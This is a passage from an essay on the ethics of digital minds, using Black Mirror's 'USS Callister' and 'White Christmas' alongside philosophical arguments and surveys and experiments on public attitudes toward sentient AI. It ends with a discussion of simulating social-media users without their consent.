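Karnofsky also suggests designing the environment to protect people. If the software could not transmit the signals of being punched or shot, nobody inside could assault anybody else. This would protect people from other inhabitants, but not from someone like Daly, who wrote Infinity and can rewrite his own version. Karnofsky describes a similar danger in politics, where a dictator who controlled a virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state whenever he was about to lose power. Once humans had spread through space, the server might be light-years from anyone who wanted to interfere. By contrast, Daly runs his world on a computer in his apartment,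 and a software update ends his rule.

Cold Takes warns against the rule "Whoever owns a server can run whatever they want on it", which would let people experiment on digital copies, force them to work, or publish them for anyone with a computer to abuse. Daly acts as though this rule were law. The technology is illegal in the world of the sequel, but the law doesn't protect the copies until someone finds out about them.

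It takes a long time for anyone outside the game to discover what Daly did. According to Netflix Tudum's *Black Mirror 'USS Callister: Into Infinity' Ending Explained*, the original Nanette starts to work it out only when she investigates complaints from players whose credits the escaped crew have stolen. Daly's private version had no other players to complain. Bostrom and his co-authors point to the same kind of difficulty when they say that digital minds can be "invisible, running deep inside some microprocessor".

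*Mind Crimes*, a Sci-fi Interfaces essay on "White Christmas", argues that exposure is more likely when a company sells copies to the public, because one of the thousands running people's homes would eventually use Morse code or its choice of songs to tell a customer what it was. This is plausible for a copy that controls the lights and the stereo, but Daly's crew control nothing in his apartment. Exposure also might not be enough, because "White Christmas" ends with police officers who know what a copy is and torture one anyway.

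Governments could try to inspect every computation, but inspectors would need access to everyone's private machines. Governments could also require manufacturers to build detectors for suffering into their hardware, but there is no reliable test for suffering in software.

### Would deleting a copy be murder?

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) suggests that deleting a digital mind "seems at worst like property damage" if other copies exist, because someone can restore it from a backup, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder. The essay explores whether quantum physics might make it impossible to copy a human brain exactly. Aaronson wanted a reason for treating people and digital copies differently that did not rest on a prejudice in favour of flesh. His reason is that it is wrong to destroy knowledge, thoughts and perspectives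 irreversibly, and worse the harder they are to replace. He considers it a great advantage that this view does not require anyone to settle whether the copies are conscious.

The DNA in Daly's fridge is a poor backup by this standard. It contains nothing that Karl's copy has learned or thought on the ship, so deleting that copy would destroy something irreplaceable even if Daly could make another.

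Suppose instead that Daly saves a complete copy of Karl every morning. He could then torture Karl to death every evening and restore him the next day with no memory of it. Each death would erase one day of Karl's memories, or only the memory of the torture if Daly saved him again just before it began. Karl would still die in agony every evening, but on Aaronson's view, the backup that makes this possible also makes each killing less serious.

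Aaronson is discussing deletion here, not torture, and he could add a separate rule against causing pain. But that rule would depend on whether the copies feel pain, so he would lose the advantage of not having to ask that question.

His view also has trouble with minds that nobody knows about. He says that deleting the last copy is like murder because it deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. But the rest of society gets nothing from Daly's crew and would not notice if they vanished. Most people who believe the crew are sentient would say that killing them is wrong because of what the crew lose.

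Aaronson also makes a possible exception for destruction by the "owner" of the thoughts and ideas. This would entitle Nanette's copy to fly into the wormhole expecting to be deleted if she owns her thoughts, but it would entitle Daly to delete her if he owns them because they are stored on his computer.

### "Lena" and "White Christmas"

"USS Callister" comes up more often in writing about television than in research on digital minds. Hamer and Gubka discuss it in *Black Mirror and Philosophy*, and according to TV Obsessive, it takes a fairly clear position on the moral status of digital copies. Bostrom's book and Aaronson's essay appeared years before the episode. Karnofsky wrote after it aired, but he introduces digital people with *The Matrix* and a simulated football player from the video game *Madden NFL 98*. To show what could go wrong, he links to a "very short story" he calls "recommended,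 but chilling".

The story is probably "Lena" (2021), by the writer qntm. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first scan of a human brain to run on a computer. The man agreed to the scan but lost control of it, and people all over the world now run copies of him. In the tone of a software manual, the article explains which tasks the copies are good at and how to get them to cooperate. Unlike Daly's crew, who have one tormentor and can all escape together on one ship, the man in "Lena" has no particular enemy, and freeing one of his copies would do nothing for the rest.

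Max Daniel used "White Christmas" to introduce s-risks in a 2017 talk, some months before Netflix released "USS Callister". The household assistants in "White Christmas" are products, so ordinary customers can benefit from the abuse without being cruel themselves. The operators can also change how fast time passes for a copy, which Daly never does. A technician breaks one copy's resistance by making her live through six months with nothing to do, while only seconds pass for him. A police officer sets another copy's clock to 1,000 years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day, and leaves him running over Christmas.

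## Experiments and surveys on how people regard digital minds

### An experiment with "White Christmas"

No published experiment appears to use "USS Callister". The closest experiment uses "White Christmas". In *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Andrew Brandt randomly assigned 102 American college students to watch one of three versions of the household assistant's story. The shortest, about four and a half minutes long, showed only the copy learning what she was. A ten-minute version added the sensory deprivation that breaks her resistance, and a twelve-minute version also showed her running her owner's home.

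Afterwards the students rated their sympathy for the copy and their concern for her welfare on four-point scales. Those who saw the longest version felt more for her than those who saw the shortest (p = 0.020 after Brandt corrected for multiple comparisons). Their general opinions did not differ between versions. On a scale from 1 to 6, students gave an average of 4.50 to the statement that such an AI deserves not to be treated cruelly, and 3.10 to the statement that humans should be able to own one. Brandt calls the first figure strong agreement, though it is only one point above the midpoint of 3.5.

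The longer clip therefore made students care more about this copy without making them more protective of digital copies in general. But the experiment can't show whether the story as a whole changed their opinions, because every group watched some of it and Brandt did not ask for those opinions beforehand. Watching the copy discover what she is may already have had most of the effect. Also, 67 of the original 169 participants gave incomplete answers and were left out of the analysis. If unsympathetic students were more likely to give up on the longer clips, those who remained would seem to have been moved by the clips even if they hadn't been.

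"USS Callister" might arouse more sympathy because viewers spend much longer with the crew and because Nanette fights back, whereas the household assistant gives in. Brandt's result does not show whether it does. It is also unclear whether watching many such stories puts people off the technology. In *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the idea may choose to watch more science fiction.

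### Sentience, autonomy and threat

Daly's crew feel pain, but they also blackmail a living woman and plan an escape. People might want to protect them because they feel pain, yet see them as dangerous because they act independently. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested the two qualities separately in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 American adults.

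Participants read about Corion, an invented AI assistant. The sentient version feels intense pleasure when a cool breeze enters the room. The autonomous version switches itself on when the breeze arrives, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They answered questions about AIs in general: whether AIs deserve respect and protection from damage, whether fairness applies to them, and whether they might harm people.

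The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Belief about AIs in general | Effect of autonomy (254 people) | Effect of sentience (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| They deserve decent treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (not significant) |
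| Fairness applies to them | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| They may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The other two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, tested all four combinations of the two qualities. Sentience again increased moral consideration, accounting for roughly 2 to 4% of the variation in answers, but no longer had a detectable effect on perceived harm. Autonomy slightly increased moral consideration. It also increased perceived harm in both experiments, but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the third and 0.3% in the fourth.

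In the second experiment, where sentience seemed threatening, participants who read only that Corion had feelings also rated it as much more autonomous (d = 1.64). They seem to have assumed that a being with feelings makes its own choices, and this assumption may have worried them. Sentience did not seem threatening in the later experiments, where participants learned whether Corion was autonomous and so had less reason to guess.

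Averaged over everything the researchers measured, sentience had an effect of 0.90 and autonomy 0.70. The effects on moral consideration alone were far smaller. The averages are a misleading guide to moral concern because they include how sentient and autonomous people thought Corion was, which the descriptions had practically told them.

People found autonomous AIs slightly more threatening but also slightly more deserving of moral consideration. In the largest experiment, however, people who read about a Corion that was both sentient and autonomous did not show reliably more moral consideration than people who read about a Corion with only one of these qualities. If viewers of "USS Callister" react similarly, most of their consideration for Nanette's copy comes from her ability to suffer, and her rebelliousness changes it little.

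But leaving one's captor to die in his chair is far more serious than reading about the wind without permission, and none of these experiments included an AI that harmed anyone. They also measured attitudes to AIs as a group, and Brandt's students show that people can sympathise more with one digital mind without changing their general views.

### Whether people accept the premise

Viewers mostly accept Brooker and Bridges's premise that the copies are sentient, but participants in experiments are much more reluctant to attribute sentience to an AI. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a series of studies by Caviola and Ali Ladak in which people imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague named Emma, who was warm, friendly and indistinguishable from a human. The researchers then told them that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously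 agreed she had real feelings. Participants still rated her feelings and other mental states far below a chimpanzee's, and 70% gave a higher rating to an ant.

In one version, Emma was a digital replica of a human being, with all the brain capacities that make people sentient. Nanette's copy is much like this, yet the description raised Emma's average rating only to about the level of the ant. Giving her a lifelike robot body had a similarly small effect. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, which covers five experiments of this kind with 3,455 participants, reports the largest increase when the AI had started as a human and gradually changed while keeping its memories. That resembles Karnofsky's neuron-by-neuron replacement, so his thought experiment may persuade ordinary people better than a description of a finished copy. Participants also disagreed widely about the more advanced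 systems, many giving them very low ratings and others very high ones.

Nanette's copy fares much better with audiences than Emma did, possibly because viewers can see and hear her, whereas Emma existed only as a written description. Viewers may also accept things during an episode that they would reject if asked about real computers. Brandt did not ask the students whether they thought a real digital copy would be conscious, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

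People's ratings and opinions may be a poor guide to how they act. In the experiment reported in *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. In each round they could earn a small bonus by harming the AI, which then vividly described its suffering, or give up the bonus and be thanked by it. On average they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds. According to Caviola, they first rated the AI's capacity to suffer at 9.5 on a scale where 100 means as much as a human, and its pleading and gratitude raised this rating only to 15.1.

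So participants gave up money in slightly more than half the rounds to spare something that most of them thought could barely suffer, if at all. They may have wanted to avoid any risk of causing suffering, or the pleading may have made them uncomfortable even though they thought it was fake. They also knew that researchers would see their choices. The game is better evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire, but it measures how willing people are to cause apparent pain for a few cents or dollars while observed. Daly is unpaid and unobserved, and he hurts his crew because he enjoys it. An experiment that people know they are taking part in is a poor way to find out how many others would do the same in private.

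### What the public says and what experts expect

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute began in 2021, is the most useful baseline for American opinion. It collected 3,500 responses from nationally representative samples across one round in 2021 and two in 2023. By 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for it.

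*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a later survey round, conducted in November and December 2024 with a representative sample of 1,099 adults. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI reached 66%, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Only 17% believed that sentient AI already existed, and another 38% weren't sure. The institute ran another round in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

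People can support a ban on sentient AI and still believe that such AI would deserve respect. Some may expect operators to behave like Daly and think it kinder never to create their victims, while others may support the ban because they fear the machines. The percentages do not distinguish these motives. They measure what people say about a kind of being that most of them don't believe exists yet, and people can agree that it deserves respect without having to do anything for it.

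The 2024 round also surveyed 1,510 people from Prolific, the online recruitment platform that supplied the participants for the Corion experiments. They expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it, and only 57% supported the ban. Most of the gap in moral concern remained after adjusting for demographic differences. This doesn't undermine the comparisons between versions of Corion, because participants were assigned to versions at random, but those experiments may understate the American public's absolute level of concern.

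People who study digital minds are much more confident that such minds are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey asked them to consider only conscious systems whose lives could go at least roughly as well or as badly as a typical human's.

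The median participant put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the probability that somebody will eventually create one at 73%. By contrast, only 35% of the representative AIMS sample said that sentient AI was possible. The median probabilities that a digital mind would exist by a given year were:

| Year | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
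| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The participants thought brain simulations were the most likely systems to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to come from machine learning. If they are right, the first digital minds that could be mistreated as Daly mistreats his crew will not be copies of real people. The participants also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could enjoy or suffer, which fits the reactions to Emma.

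The sample probably leans towards people who already take digital minds seriously, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups devoted to the subject. In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola accepts that this may have inflated the estimates, but suggests that studying the subject might also make people take it more seriously. Caviola adds that a separate survey of AI researchers, identified through their conference publications, gave very similar answers. This eases the concern about recruitment somewhat, but it gives less reason to trust the forecasts, because AI researchers have no special knowledge of what makes a system conscious and neither group has a record of correct predictions on the question. Caviola calls the survey "extremely speculative" and says some participants were reluctant to give a number at all.

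### Copying people without asking them

Daly's crime begins with copying people, and researchers already do something similar. *Clones in the Machine* (Brooke, 2025) criticises building simulated versions of social-media users from their posts and interactions without their consent. In one case, Prateek Puri and colleagues downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 users, reconstructed the network through which they shared misinformation, and changed the algorithms to see how the simulated users would interact. Nobody claims that these simulations feel anything, so the people who might have a complaint are the users who were copied.

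The ethics board that approved the project decided that explicit consent was unnecessary because the data were public. Brooke objects that a collection of somebody's posts is different from a replica that predicts what they will do next. Daly could use the board's reasoning to defend himself, since Nanette had thrown her coffee lid away and anyone could have picked it up. In both cases, the material was easy to obtain, but its source might not agree to what somebody made from it. Brooke makes a similar comparison with Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient whose cells researchers used for decades without her consent.

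A working simulation of a user may also remain on a researcher's computer after that person deletes their account or asks for their data to be erased. Brooke proposes that people donate their data, and that an online dashboard show them when a study uses it and let them withdraw from future studies.

This argument concerns what researchers owe users, and Brooke does not measure how many of the 10,000 would have objected. Some users have objected to a related practice. In 2023, people on Reddit and Stack Overflow deleted their contributions in protest when they learned that companies would train language models on them.
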